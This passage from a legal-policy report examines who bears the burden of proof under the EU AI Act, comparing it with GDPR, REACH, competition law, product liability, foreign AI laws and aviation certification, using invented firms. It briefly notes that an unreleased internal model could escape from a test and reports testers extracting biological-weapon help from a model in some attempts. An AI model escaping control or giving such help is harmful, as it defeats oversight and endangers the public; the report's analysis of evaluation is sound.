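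A woman whom Alder's program rejects may still be able to use the GDPR. The employer is normally the controller of her application data, and must be able to show that it processed the data fairly. Under EU equality law, once she establishes facts from which a court may presume sex discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. Under either law, the employer will need Alder's test results.

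### Chemicals: registration and permission

REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, dates from 2006 and is known for the rule "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency before selling it and submit data on its properties and hazards. Larger quantities require more data.

Registration is less demanding than the slogan suggests. The agency first checks only that the dossier is complete, and the company may go ahead after three weeks if it hears nothing. The agency must later examine the quality of at least a fifth of the dossiers, so a company can sell a substance for years on the basis of poor tests. Even so, under REACH the regulator receives the data at the start, whereas Alder keeps its file to itself until somebody asks for it.

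REACH requires anyone using the most dangerous substances, such as some that cause cancer, to get the Commission's permission. This requirement applies once the EU has put a substance on the authorisation list and a cut-off date has passed, though certain uses are exempt. An applicant that cannot show that it can adequately control the risks must show that the benefits to society outweigh them and that there is no suitable alternative.

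DCC Maastricht, a pigment supplier, applied for permission to keep selling two bright pigments, a yellow and a red, that contain lead and chromium. Customers used them in products such as road markings and industrial paints. DCC argued that alternatives performed less well. Other companies said in the public consultation that they already sold safer substitutes, and Sweden opposed the permission. The Commission authorised the pigments in 2016, but only for uses where their performance was necessary, and required DCC's customers to report on possible alternatives.

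Sweden sued and won. In *Sweden v Commission* (2019), the General Court held that if real uncertainty about the alternatives remains after everyone has submitted evidence, the applicant has not met its burden and the Commission must refuse permission. The conditions on the permission counted against the Commission because they left customers to settle a question that the Commission should have answered first. The Court of Justice upheld the result in 2021, and neither court had to find that the substitutes were good enough.

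Under a rule like this, Cedar could not have released its language model. The Commission's own biologists disagreed widely about how often the model gives useful help with a biological weapon, so the uncertainty was much more than trivial.

REACH applies the licensing rule, which fully reverses the burden of proof, only to substances that officials have already identified as dangerous. The officials have to justify putting a substance on the authorisation list. To restrict a substance that is not on the list, the authorities normally have to show that it poses an unacceptable risk.

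### Competition: one article, two burdens

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. Its third paragraph exempts agreements with enough benefits, provided that consumers get a fair share of them, the restrictions are necessary and some competition remains. Under Article 2 of Regulation 1/2003, whoever alleges an infringement has to prove it, and a company that claims the exemption has to prove that the agreement meets the conditions.

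MasterCard's dispute with the Commission shows how much depends on the second half. When a customer paid by card, the shop's bank paid a fee to the customer's bank, and MasterCard set the default amount. In 2007 the Commission found that these fees restricted competition by putting a floor under the price that shops paid to accept cards. MasterCard replied that the fees had helped the card network grow, which also benefited shops. That was plausible, but MasterCard could not show that the fees had produced the benefits, so it did not get the exemption. The Commission imposed no fine but required MasterCard to withdraw the fees, and the Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2014.

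An authority still has to examine the company's evidence properly. The drug maker GlaxoSmithKline charged Spanish wholesalers more for medicines meant for export, and argued that the extra income paid for research. The Commission refused an exemption. In 2009 the Court of Justice upheld a ruling that the Commission had not adequately examined the company's economic evidence. A company can win if its evidence is good enough to require an answer and the authority gives none.

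Cedar's attempt to rebut the presumption of systemic risk works in much the same way. The Commission relies on the operation count, as it relied on MasterCard's restriction of competition, and Cedar then has to prove that its model deserves different treatment. The competition cases suggest that Cedar could get a rejection annulled if the Commission ignored good benchmark results, but not merely because those results left it unclear whether the model deserved different treatment. Kalintiri proposes putting the whole burden of persuasion on the Commission, so that companies in competition cases would no longer bear this burden of proof.

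Until 2004, companies that wanted the exemption generally had to notify the Commission of their agreements and ask for it. They now assess their own agreements, as Alder assesses its own program, but they must still prove that the exemption applies if someone challenges them. So self-certification by a provider does not determine who has the burden of proof later.

### Product liability: how the file could decide a claim

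The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. It covers products, including software, that go on the market after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the original date of 9 December, which would have left products launched that day under neither the old law nor the new one.

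Elm, another invented company, launches a program in 2028 that ranks emergency calls by urgency, which is a high-risk use under the AI Act. A year later, a man calls with chest pain. The program gives him a low priority, the ambulance takes 50 minutes, and he suffers permanent heart damage. He sues Elm, which counts as a manufacturer under recital 13 of the pre-publication text of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024).

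Under Article 10, he has to prove that the program was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. He doesn't know how the program works, but if he presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court must order Elm to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The file that Elm wrote for the AI Act is an obvious first document to request.

| What the court discovers | Probable effect |
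|---|---|
| Elm has the test reports but refuses to disclose them | The court presumes a defect |
| The program has no logging function, contrary to Article 12 of the AI Act | The court presumes a defect |
| Elm lawfully deleted the log of the call after six months | No presumption for this reason alone |
| Elm never wrote a file | Uncertain |
| Elm discloses everything, but the cause remains unclear | The court presumes a defect if one is "likely" and proof is excessively difficult |

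The missing logging function helps the claimant because the directive presumes a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against the kind of harm that occurred. Recital 46 gives missing logging equipment as an example, though it does not name the AI Act. A missing CE marking would help the claimant much less, since the marking itself does little to protect people from ambulance delays.

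The missing file is a harder case. Elm has to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". Under the recitals, this can include a new document that compiles existing data, but not a test that Elm never ran. In an industry with no duty to keep records, a company could benefit from having none. The AI Act limits that advantage because the missing file is itself a breach. The man would argue that documentation rules exist to protect patients, and Elm would argue that they exist to help inspectors. His argument is stronger if Elm also skipped the risk assessment, which is plainly a safety measure.

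The retention periods only partly match the time limits for claims. Elm must keep its file for ten years, which is also how long claims are normally possible under the directive. But a victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the logs may be gone before the victim sues, so a claimant should ask for them immediately.

Even full disclosure may leave the judge unsure. Suppose the national standard of proof is 90% and the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the program was defective. Normally the man would lose. But if the technology makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect is likely, and the court must then presume it. He does not have to explain the AI system's inner workings. Elm can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing in tests that the program ranked similar calls correctly.

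According to recital 48, the rule lowers the standard while "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". That is accurate at the start of the trial, but once the presumption applies, Elm will probably lose if its rebuttal is inconclusive. The law firm Jones Day writes in *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* that the claimant's burden survives "nominally" and that the presumptions may weaken it considerably.

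Complying with the AI Act does not protect Elm from liability. Elm can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. This test is stricter than the "generally acknowledged state of the art" in the high-risk rules, and member states may remove the defence for some products. Because Elm controls the software updates, it can't avoid liability by proving that one of them introduced the defect after launch.

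The directive takes effect between private parties only through national laws. According to Jones Day, only Hungary had adopted one in June 2026, and ten other states had published drafts. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Until parliament acts, a victim there may have to rely on the old law, though the courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

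The directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it does not help Alder's rejected applicants. The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 might have helped them. It would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims over AI (recital in EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2022)495*). Under certain conditions, courts could have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud (2026), *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*) and has defended that decision (Soares (2026), *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act was already a full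 rulebook (Stanciuc (2026), *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kokalari overlooks the difference between a fine, which goes to the public purse, and compensation, which goes to the victim. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants the new law to cover testing and development too, which would matter for incidents like those of July 2026, because the AI Act may not apply to them.

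### Where the AI Act fits

The AI Act has elements of each system. This table lists its main rules from the heaviest burden on the company to the lightest. The last column is an interpretation, because no court has ruled on these points.

| Rule in the AI Act | Closest equivalent | Who probably loses if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Notified body's certificate for some biometric systems | REACH authorisation | The company |
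| Rebuttal of the presumption of systemic risk | Competition exemption | The company |
| Showing that a high-risk system conforms, on request | GDPR accountability | Arguably the company if the result is an order, the authority if it is a fine |
| Showing "alternative adequate means" of compliance for a model | GDPR accountability | The company in the assessment, the Commission if it wants to fine |
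| Commission's request for safeguards after an evaluation | REACH restriction, with a lower threshold | The company, once the concern is serious and substantiated |
| Red lines, and fines generally | Competition infringement | The authority |

Only the notified body's certificate is a licence, because the company cannot sell the system without another party's approval. Most of the paperwork, including Alder's file and Cedar's risk assessments, resembles accountability. The red lines are ordinary prohibitions and resemble neither.

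Overall, the Act is much less strict than REACH authorisation and fairly close to the GDPR. The Act specifies in more detail than the GDPR does what companies must write down, but the Court has already treated the GDPR's requirement to "demonstrate" compliance as a real obligation and has not yet interpreted the AI Act's requirement. Micklitz and Sartor also see a parallel with financial and accounting regulation, and think the Act took from it the practice of relying on private companies to protect public goods.

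### Whether it is fair to make the company prove its case

The usual argument for reversing the burden of proof is proof proximity, meaning that the company, not the victim, holds the evidence. The product-liability directive is based on the same reasoning, and its recitals refer to manufacturers' expert knowledge and better information.

This argument justifies the burden of production better than the burden of persuasion. Once Elm has disclosed everything, both sides have the same documents, and it is no longer obvious why Elm should lose if the documents are inconclusive. One reason to rule against a company in that situation is that it often decides how much evidence there is. Alder could have tested its program on far more applicants, so it is fair to hold the remaining doubt against it. But if two competent biologists disagree about the same answers from Cedar's model, another thousand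 tests may not help, and Cedar is less to blame for the uncertainty.

Another reason is that the company chose to sell the product and profits from it. This is a stronger reason to make the company pay compensation for harm than to ban a product that may be harmless. In Burnat and Davidson's model, liability tied to the harm itself gives a vendor a reason to reduce risk even when regulators struggle to obtain evidence. Product liability only approximates this, because the victim still has to prove a defect or the facts needed for a presumption.

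The main objection to putting the burden of persuasion on companies is that it also removes harmless products from the market. Suppose regulators review 1,000 AI products, of which 100 are dangerous, and the evidence is inconclusive for 30% of the dangerous products and 30% of the harmless ones. If the authority has the burden, 30 dangerous products stay on sale, whereas if the companies have it, those 30 are removed along with 270 harmless ones. Reversing the burden is worthwhile only if leaving a dangerous product on the market does more than nine times as much damage as removing a harmless one. In general, if *q* is the share of doubtful products that are dangerous, the ratio of the first harm to the second has to exceed (1 − *q*)/*q*.

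A model that might help someone start a pandemic could easily pass that test, but the case for reversal is much weaker for a tool that copies details from CVs into a table. REACH makes a similar distinction by requiring permission only for the worst substances. The calculation somewhat understates the case for reversal, though, because it assumes that companies would do the same tests under both rules. A company that loses when the evidence is inconclusive has a reason to test more, which should leave fewer products in doubt.

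Testing costs small companies proportionately more. A €50,000 bias test would cost Alder 0.6% of its yearly turnover, but would cost a competitor a hundred times its size 0.006%. Burnat and Davidson cite research suggesting that compliance costs can strengthen the largest companies. Januschewsky, who builds his own software in Austria and is about to let other people test his first app, thinks the new product liability rules matter more to small software businesses than the AI Act does.

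REACH reduces this problem by making companies that register the same substance share data and submit much of the dossier jointly. Providers of recruitment tools cannot share test results, because each program behaves differently, but they could split the cost of a large set of job applications to test them on. That would help small companies more than simpler forms do.

The product-liability directive gives small software makers narrower relief. If a ten-person firm supplies Elm's speech recognition, Elm can agree by contract not to reclaim damages from it. The man with heart damage can still sue the firm if its component was defective, and no contract can take away that right.

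## The Act's reach abroad and AI laws in other countries

A Belgian authority can easily get Alder's file, because the company's office, staff and customers are in Europe. Most developers of the most advanced AI models are in the United States and China. The EU makes them produce evidence as a condition of selling in Europe, which works only while they want to sell there and their own governments let them.

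### How the EU reaches a developer abroad

Suppose Cedar is based in Texas and has no office in Europe. Under Article 2, the AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. Selling access online counts as placing a model on the market, and so does offering a free download in the course of business. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini makes the same point about American companies in *ЕС получил право проверять модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google* (2026), a Russian news report.

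Article 54 requires Cedar to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, which could be a law firm, before it offers its model there. The representative has to check that Cedar has written its technical documentation and met its other duties, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after launch, and give it to the AI Office on request. If the representative has reason to think that Cedar is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Providers of free and open-source models need no representative unless the model has systemic risk.

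The AI Office can therefore get documents from the representative inside the EU. But the representative does not hold the model, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine only the provider.

Cedar risks a fine of €60 million for one infringement, which is 3% of its worldwide turnover. If the fine were 3% of its €500 million in EU sales, it would be only €15 million. Basing the fine on worldwide turnover makes it larger, but gives companies no more reason to sell in Europe. A company with the same turnover and only €40 million in EU sales would also risk €60 million, and might prefer to leave.

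The Commission might also struggle to collect its fines. National courts in the EU enforce them, but American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' penalties. If Cedar has no assets in Europe, the stronger threat is an order to withdraw the model, which would cost it up to €500 million a year in sales.

Using these powers can also provoke a political backlash. In July 2026 the EU fined Google almost $1 billion under another law, the Digital Markets Act, and Donald Trump threatened substantial tariffs, according to *ЕС получил право проверять модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google*.

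### Where the duty stops

The Act does not apply to AI systems that a company supplies exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The public version of Cedar's model is still covered if an army buys it, but if Cedar builds a separate version for the army alone, the AI Office will probably never see any evidence about it. Schwab and colleagues found similar exclusions in many of the jurisdictions they studied. Korea's AI law leaves the details of its exclusion to a presidential decree, so the government can change them without a new statute.

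Whether the Commission can evaluate models before release is less clear. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can. That probably overstates its powers, because Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission could reply that providers must notify it of some models before training begins, so an unreleased model cannot be entirely outside the Act. Cedar could answer that a duty to notify does not include a duty to allow testing.

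The Act may never apply to a model that its developer doesn't release. Suppose Cedar trains a more powerful model and lets only its own engineers use it. According to recital 97, a model used for purely internal processes does not count as placed on the market if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. If the internal model writes most of the code for Cedar's public service, the AI Office can argue that it is essential. If it only does research for the next model, Cedar has the better argument that it is not. An internal model can still be dangerous, because someone could steal it or it could escape from a test.

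Cedar can also sell a model everywhere except the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, that company becomes the model's provider. It then has to document training it never saw. This discourages companies from importing the model, but it does not make the developer provide any evidence.

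### The disputes over Mythos and other American models

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and gave it only to selected organisations. A month later OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no statutory powers over developers, had already tested Mythos.

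The Decoder concluded that EU regulators depended on companies volunteering access, which was true in May because the Commission could not demand access until 2 August. Anthropic's Mythos also went almost exclusively to American organisations at first, according to Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos*. If Anthropic had not placed it on the EU market, the Commission's new power would not have covered it even after 2 August.

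The US government was a further obstacle. It initially opposed sharing Mythos with foreign governments, according to unnamed sources in StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*. China Daily's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June after the US Department of Commerce issued an order on national-security grounds. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic, according to InfoCom's *Οι αμερικανικοί έλεγχοι στα frontier models επηρεάζουν OpenAI, Anthropic και Ευρώπη* (2026). An AI Office official therefore could not have gained access by travelling to the United States.

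Two weeks later OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations at the government's request. The first approvals were only for partners in the United States, according to news.at's *Tauziehen um Anwendungsrechte für neue KI aus den USA*.

The Commission protested that such restrictions should not discriminate against partners (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). It had no remedy under the AI Act, which regulates models on the European market but does not oblige anyone to sell there.

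Unlike the Mythos preview, Fable 5 had been in use in Europe. Anthropic's duties as a provider began when it launched the model there, so the documentation should exist even though the model left the market. From 2 August the AI Office could demand that documentation. It would have had more difficulty enforcing access to the model for testing if an American order still prohibited that access. Anthropic could have argued that its refusal was neither intentional nor negligent because it had no lawful choice. No court has considered this defence under the AI Act.

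In September the Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5. ENISA did not have access to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). It already had access to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra. The Commission attributed the Mythos access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and nothing suggests that the Commission used its power to evaluate models. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, but its findings could help the AI Office.

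The Commission's most severe measure is to take a model off the EU market. That does not deter a developer whose own government has already told it to stop serving Europeans, but those restrictions did not last long. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* points out that American developers need European revenue to help pay for training and data centres, which gives the EU some leverage.

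Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, suggested persuading Anthropic to move to the EU. That would put its staff and computers within reach of European regulators, but Sevenard and Cook (2026) consider it unrealistic in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*. In a July action plan, the Commission conceded that the most advanced capabilities come mainly from outside the EU and that their availability often depends on what Sevenard and Cook call "non-transparent processes".

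### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

A developer would gain less by avoiding Europe if other large markets required the same evidence. Schwab and colleagues looked for such requirements in twenty jurisdictions that do not host a developer of the most advanced models. These include the EU, France, Germany, the UK, Japan, Korea, India, Brazil and Kenya. Five researchers read laws, official guidance, strategies and bills published up to 30 July 2026. They recorded each relevant provision, who had to act and whether the text was binding. They also recorded when a complete search found no rule on a subject.

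The study found 136 provisions on testing AI or checking claims about it, but only six were in binding law. Ninety allowed or required the party responsible for the AI to assess itself, and thirty allowed or required an independent assessor. It groups the main approaches into four families.

| Family | Main examples | Who produces the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duty on the provider | EU | The developer |
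| The state as evaluator | UK, Japan, Canada | A public body, usually with the developer's agreement |
| Published methods | Singapore, India | Anyone who chooses to use them |
| Borrowed authority | Australia, United Arab Emirates | Suppliers and supervised companies, such as banks |

The fourth family uses powers that an authority already has for another reason. A government that buys software can require test results from the seller, as New South Wales does through rules for its agencies. Japan, which is in the study's second family, similarly uses check sheets for suppliers of generative AI. These arrangements can put the whole burden on the seller without any AI law, because a customer with doubts can buy something else. But a developer that sells nothing to the government can ignore them.

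No jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU had adopted the Act's category of general-purpose AI model by name as a basis for evaluation duties. The term "general-purpose AI" is more common. The study counts eight definitions of it but only five definitions of any kind in EU law, so at least three must come from elsewhere. Those definitions do not create an equivalent of the EU's model category.

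Korea's AI law comes closest to the EU's. It sets a threshold of 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's, and requires developers of models above it to assess and manage risks and report the results to the science ministry. These duties apply only if the model is also state of the art and meets a test of severity. Cedar's model, at 1.8 × 10^25 operations, falls below the threshold. For a model above it, the authority would by default have to prove the other two conditions, whereas in the EU the computation alone triggers the presumption. The highest fine under the Korean law is 30 million won, less than €20,000.

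The study's abstract says no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on a model developer to evaluate its model, but its results count Article 30 of the Korean law as such a duty. The abstract is probably closer to the truth, because Article 30 mainly asks companies to try to have high-impact AI checked in advance.

Other limits of the study matter more. The researchers based their categories partly on the EU Act, which makes the EU's rules look more complete, and they examined what the rules say but not whether anyone obeys them. An expert on Japan told them that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would impose binding duties on providers, but none had passed when the study ended.

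### US states and China

The study leaves out the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. China and several American states have their own AI rules.

| Law | Which AI | What the developer must show | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | A full justification for accepting the risks | The AI Office | By release, with later updates |
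| California's SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties on developers earning over $500 million | A safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | The public, and a state office for risks from internal use | By release, and normally every three months for internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same as California | Largely the same as California | The public and a new state office | By release, with later updates |
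| China's rules on generative AI | Public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people | Test results that meet fixed pass rates | The cyberspace regulator | Before launch |

California requires a large developer to publish its framework and follow it, and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The developer does not need the state's approval for the framework. If the attorney general seeks a penalty, the state has to prove a violation, so the developer bears mainly the burden of production. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

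SB 53 reverses the burden of persuasion in one kind of dispute. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to the employer's retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This protects employees who might reveal what the developer's framework leaves out.

California also covers some of what the EU misses. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, and must send summaries of its assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A developer that releases one model while keeping a better one for itself therefore has to tell California something about the better one, though summaries are much less useful than the full results.

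New York's law is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. The version the legislature first passed would also have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban, so the final law focuses on disclosure.

Illinois's SB 315 includes independent audits, which California does not require. An auditor can discover that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, which nobody could tell from a published summary. But an auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its own framework has no reason to object if that framework set a weak threshold. Audits also tend to review past conduct, so they are better at exposing broken promises than at preventing a release.

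China sets the threshold itself. A provider has to assess its service and file the results before launch, and the regulator can run its own tests. The procedure is formally a filing but works much like a licence, because the service cannot launch publicly without completing it, so the provider bears both burdens.

The Chinese standard requires a model to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of at least 1,000 questions. The tester also draws at least 300 questions from a separate list of questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of harmless questions, so a provider cannot pass by making it refuse everything.

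Fixed pass rates make it easy to tell who has failed, but they can be badly chosen. The Commission's testers got detailed answers about biological weapons from Cedar's model in 45 of 1,000 attempts, and that 95.5% refusal rate would pass. Chance also affects the result, because the test has only 300 questions. A model may answer at most 15 of them, and one whose true refusal rate is 93% would stay within that limit about one time in ten.

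The Chinese tests mostly cover prohibited content, including political content, and do not measure whether a model helps a beginner make a weapon. Another country could still copy the method and choose different questions. When the AI Office reviews the Code of Practice, it could use the method to set minimum standards for the best-understood risks.

### Accepting evidence from abroad

Countries can accept each other's tests without having the same laws. Article 39 of the Act lets a foreign assessment body do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the requirements for European ones or an equivalent standard. Under such an agreement, a company in Osaka that needs a notified body's certificate to sell its crowd face-recognition software in the EU could have the software tested in Japan.

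Such arrangements are called mutual recognition agreements. The EU has them with countries including Japan, the United States and Australia for certain other products. They usually leave each side's rules unchanged, so the assessor in Osaka would apply EU law to products going to the EU. This makes compliance cheaper for exporters but creates no duty for products that stay in Japan.

Article 39 would also help few AI companies, because most providers in the listed areas assess themselves, as Alder does. The Act provides no notified bodies for general-purpose models, so a foreign laboratory cannot certify Cedar's model under the Act. Cedar could use the laboratory's results only as part of its own evidence.

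Recognition can end for reasons unrelated to the quality of the tests. In 2021, talks on a broader agreement between Switzerland and the EU collapsed, and the EU did not update the part of their recognition agreement that covered medical devices. Swiss manufacturers lost their easier access to the EU market and had to appoint representatives there.

For general-purpose models, cooperation between public testing institutes is more promising. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes the EU, the United States, the UK, Japan, Korea and Kenya. Christoph describes the network's work on shared approaches to evaluation and documentation, and argues that regulators elsewhere could build on EU evidence if it proves useful and portable.

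Suppose Cedar tells the AI Office that its model raised the share of beginners with a workable laboratory plan by 10 percentage points, while a Korean institute reports only how many exam questions the model answered. Neither can use the other's result to check its own. If both used the same tasks and graders, they could combine their samples and reduce sampling error.

The AI Office cannot simply forward Cedar's Model Report to Seoul, because the Act protects confidential information. Article 78 allows exchanges with foreign regulators under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. Foreign regulators could more easily send information to the AI Office. Schwab and colleagues suggest that a country could record serious incidents using the Code of Practice's categories and share them with the AI Office. Kenya might then report a failure that it has no power to punish, and the AI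 Office could use the report to question the developer. Schwab and colleagues also warn that the better-resourced side tends to set the agenda in such partnerships.

### How far the duty could spread without a treaty

Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether other countries need to copy the EU's rules. One view is that developers will keep a single model for every market but write the full documentation only for Europe, because producing a second, shorter file is cheap. The other is that the European requirements will become the global minimum, because the safety measures in the Code of Practice apply to the model itself and making a different version for each market costs too much.

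Each view is probably right about a different part of the work. If Cedar trains its model to refuse dangerous questions, customers in Brazil benefit too, though Cedar could switch off a separate filter there. Brazil's regulator would still not receive the Model Report. Safer behaviour can spread through the market, but companies only have a duty to hand over evidence where a law or contract in that country requires it.

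California, New York and Korea have already copied part of the Act's burden of production. Their laws set higher compute thresholds than the EU's, impose much smaller penalties and require less detail. The burden of persuasion has spread less. Among the laws compared here, only China's makes the developer satisfy a regulator before launch, and it mainly addresses other risks.

California narrows the gap left by the Act, because it can require information from a developer that withholds its best model from Europe. State officials can also reach the company's offices and staff, which the AI Office cannot. But a federal law could override the state laws, and the federal government itself restricted European access in June.

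Even if every country in the study copied the AI Act, some developers would still not have to give this kind of evidence to anyone. A military laboratory would normally be excluded. A company that uses its model only for research on the next one might also be excluded, if it operates outside the states whose laws cover internal use. A developer that serves only its home market would have to answer to its own government, but to no other. These developers may have some of the most capable models, and other countries could not pressure them by threatening to block their sales, because they sell nothing there.

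In November 2026 Uuk reported that Brussels was considering a global AI deal after the US midterm elections. An agreement would need the United States and China to accept duties for their own developers, including some that never sell in Europe.

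## Civil aviation and Iraq: international regimes that required a demonstration

If the United States, China and the EU agreed on duties for AI developers, they would have to decide who proves compliance to whom. Cedar could answer to foreign inspectors, or to its own government, which would then have to satisfy the others that it supervises Cedar properly. Civil aviation has mostly relied on home governments since the 1940s. The UN Security Council required Iraq itself to prove compliance, and Iraq no longer had its banned stockpiles but could not prove that they were gone.

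### From the factory to foreign airspace

An aircraft maker first has to convince its own government. In the United States, it must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new design meets every applicable requirement, and the FAA issues a type certificate only if it agrees. Boeing therefore bears the burdens of both production and persuasion, like the face-recognition company that needs a notified body's certificate.

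Under FAA guidance, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A hundred test aircraft flying ten hours a day would need more than 2,700 years to cover that many hours, so the maker has to rely on calculations. Those calculations rest on assumptions, for example about how quickly pilots react when something breaks.

Other governments then accept much of this work under the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets the minimum standards. Article 33 of the convention, as quoted in ICAO's *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*, requires states to recognise a certificate of airworthiness from the country that registered an aircraft, provided that country's requirements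 meet or exceed those standards.

A certificate of airworthiness covers one aircraft. An Ethiopian certificate lets an American-designed plane on Ethiopia's register fly to Paris, but Ethiopia first has to decide whether to trust the American approval of the design. Many countries settle this question through bilateral agreements. Without them, manufacturers could have to repeat their tests and analyses for every importing country, according to the FAA circular *AC 21-18* (1982). The importing country's safety standards still apply, but its officials don't have to repeat all of the exporting country's work.

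*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that ICAO audits how well each state oversees aviation and publishes the results. ICAO does not certify aircraft, and it cannot punish a state that does badly, but other states can. If the FAA finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. A government therefore has to answer to other governments for the regulator that its manufacturers answer to for their aircraft. A state that fails may also get help. After Kyrgyzstan did poorly in a 2016 audit, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials.

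### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

The FAA invited specialists from nine other aviation authorities, including those of China and the EU, to examine how it had certified the flight controls. Their findings appeared in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to a unit of Boeing employees acting on its behalf. The panel objected that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. It did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use.

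Part of the problem was that MCAS changed during certification. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed, then adapted it for low speeds and made it much more aggressive. Some of the certification documents still described the earlier version. A decision to remove MCAS from the draft pilots' manual also left the FAA board responsible for training without complete information about the system. The panel heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf. It also found the paperwork so extensive and fragmented that it was hard to tell whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance.

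Boeing had met much of its burden of production, since there were plenty of documents. The FAA was supposed to decide whether they were convincing, but it had partly delegated that decision to Boeing.

The FAA also certified the MAX under a rule for modified products. It had first certified the 737 in 1967, and for a new version the manufacturer has to reassess only the parts that change and the areas those changes affect. The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, but that the rule did not adequately address how multiple changes add up and interact. The Code of Practice's exception for "similarly safe or safer" models carries the same risk. Cedar could misjudge a new version if it checked each new tool separately and never tested what the model can do with all of them together.

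The panel's chair, Christopher Hart, wrote that complying with every applicable rule does not necessarily make a complex aircraft safe, because the rules do not cover interactions that nobody foresaw.

### How other states withdrew their trust

China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. Indonesia, Singapore, Australia, the UK and the EU followed within two days. On 12 March the FAA said it saw no basis for a grounding and that no other authority had given it data to justify one. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, citing evidence from the crash site and new satellite data.

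For those few days, regulators with roughly the same inconclusive evidence placed the burden of proof differently. The FAA treated its certificate as valid until somebody showed that the aircraft was unsafe, while the other authorities wanted proof that it was safe before they let it fly again. After the first crash, the FAA had ordered new instructions for pilots but let the aircraft keep flying, even after estimating in one analysis that, without a repair, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

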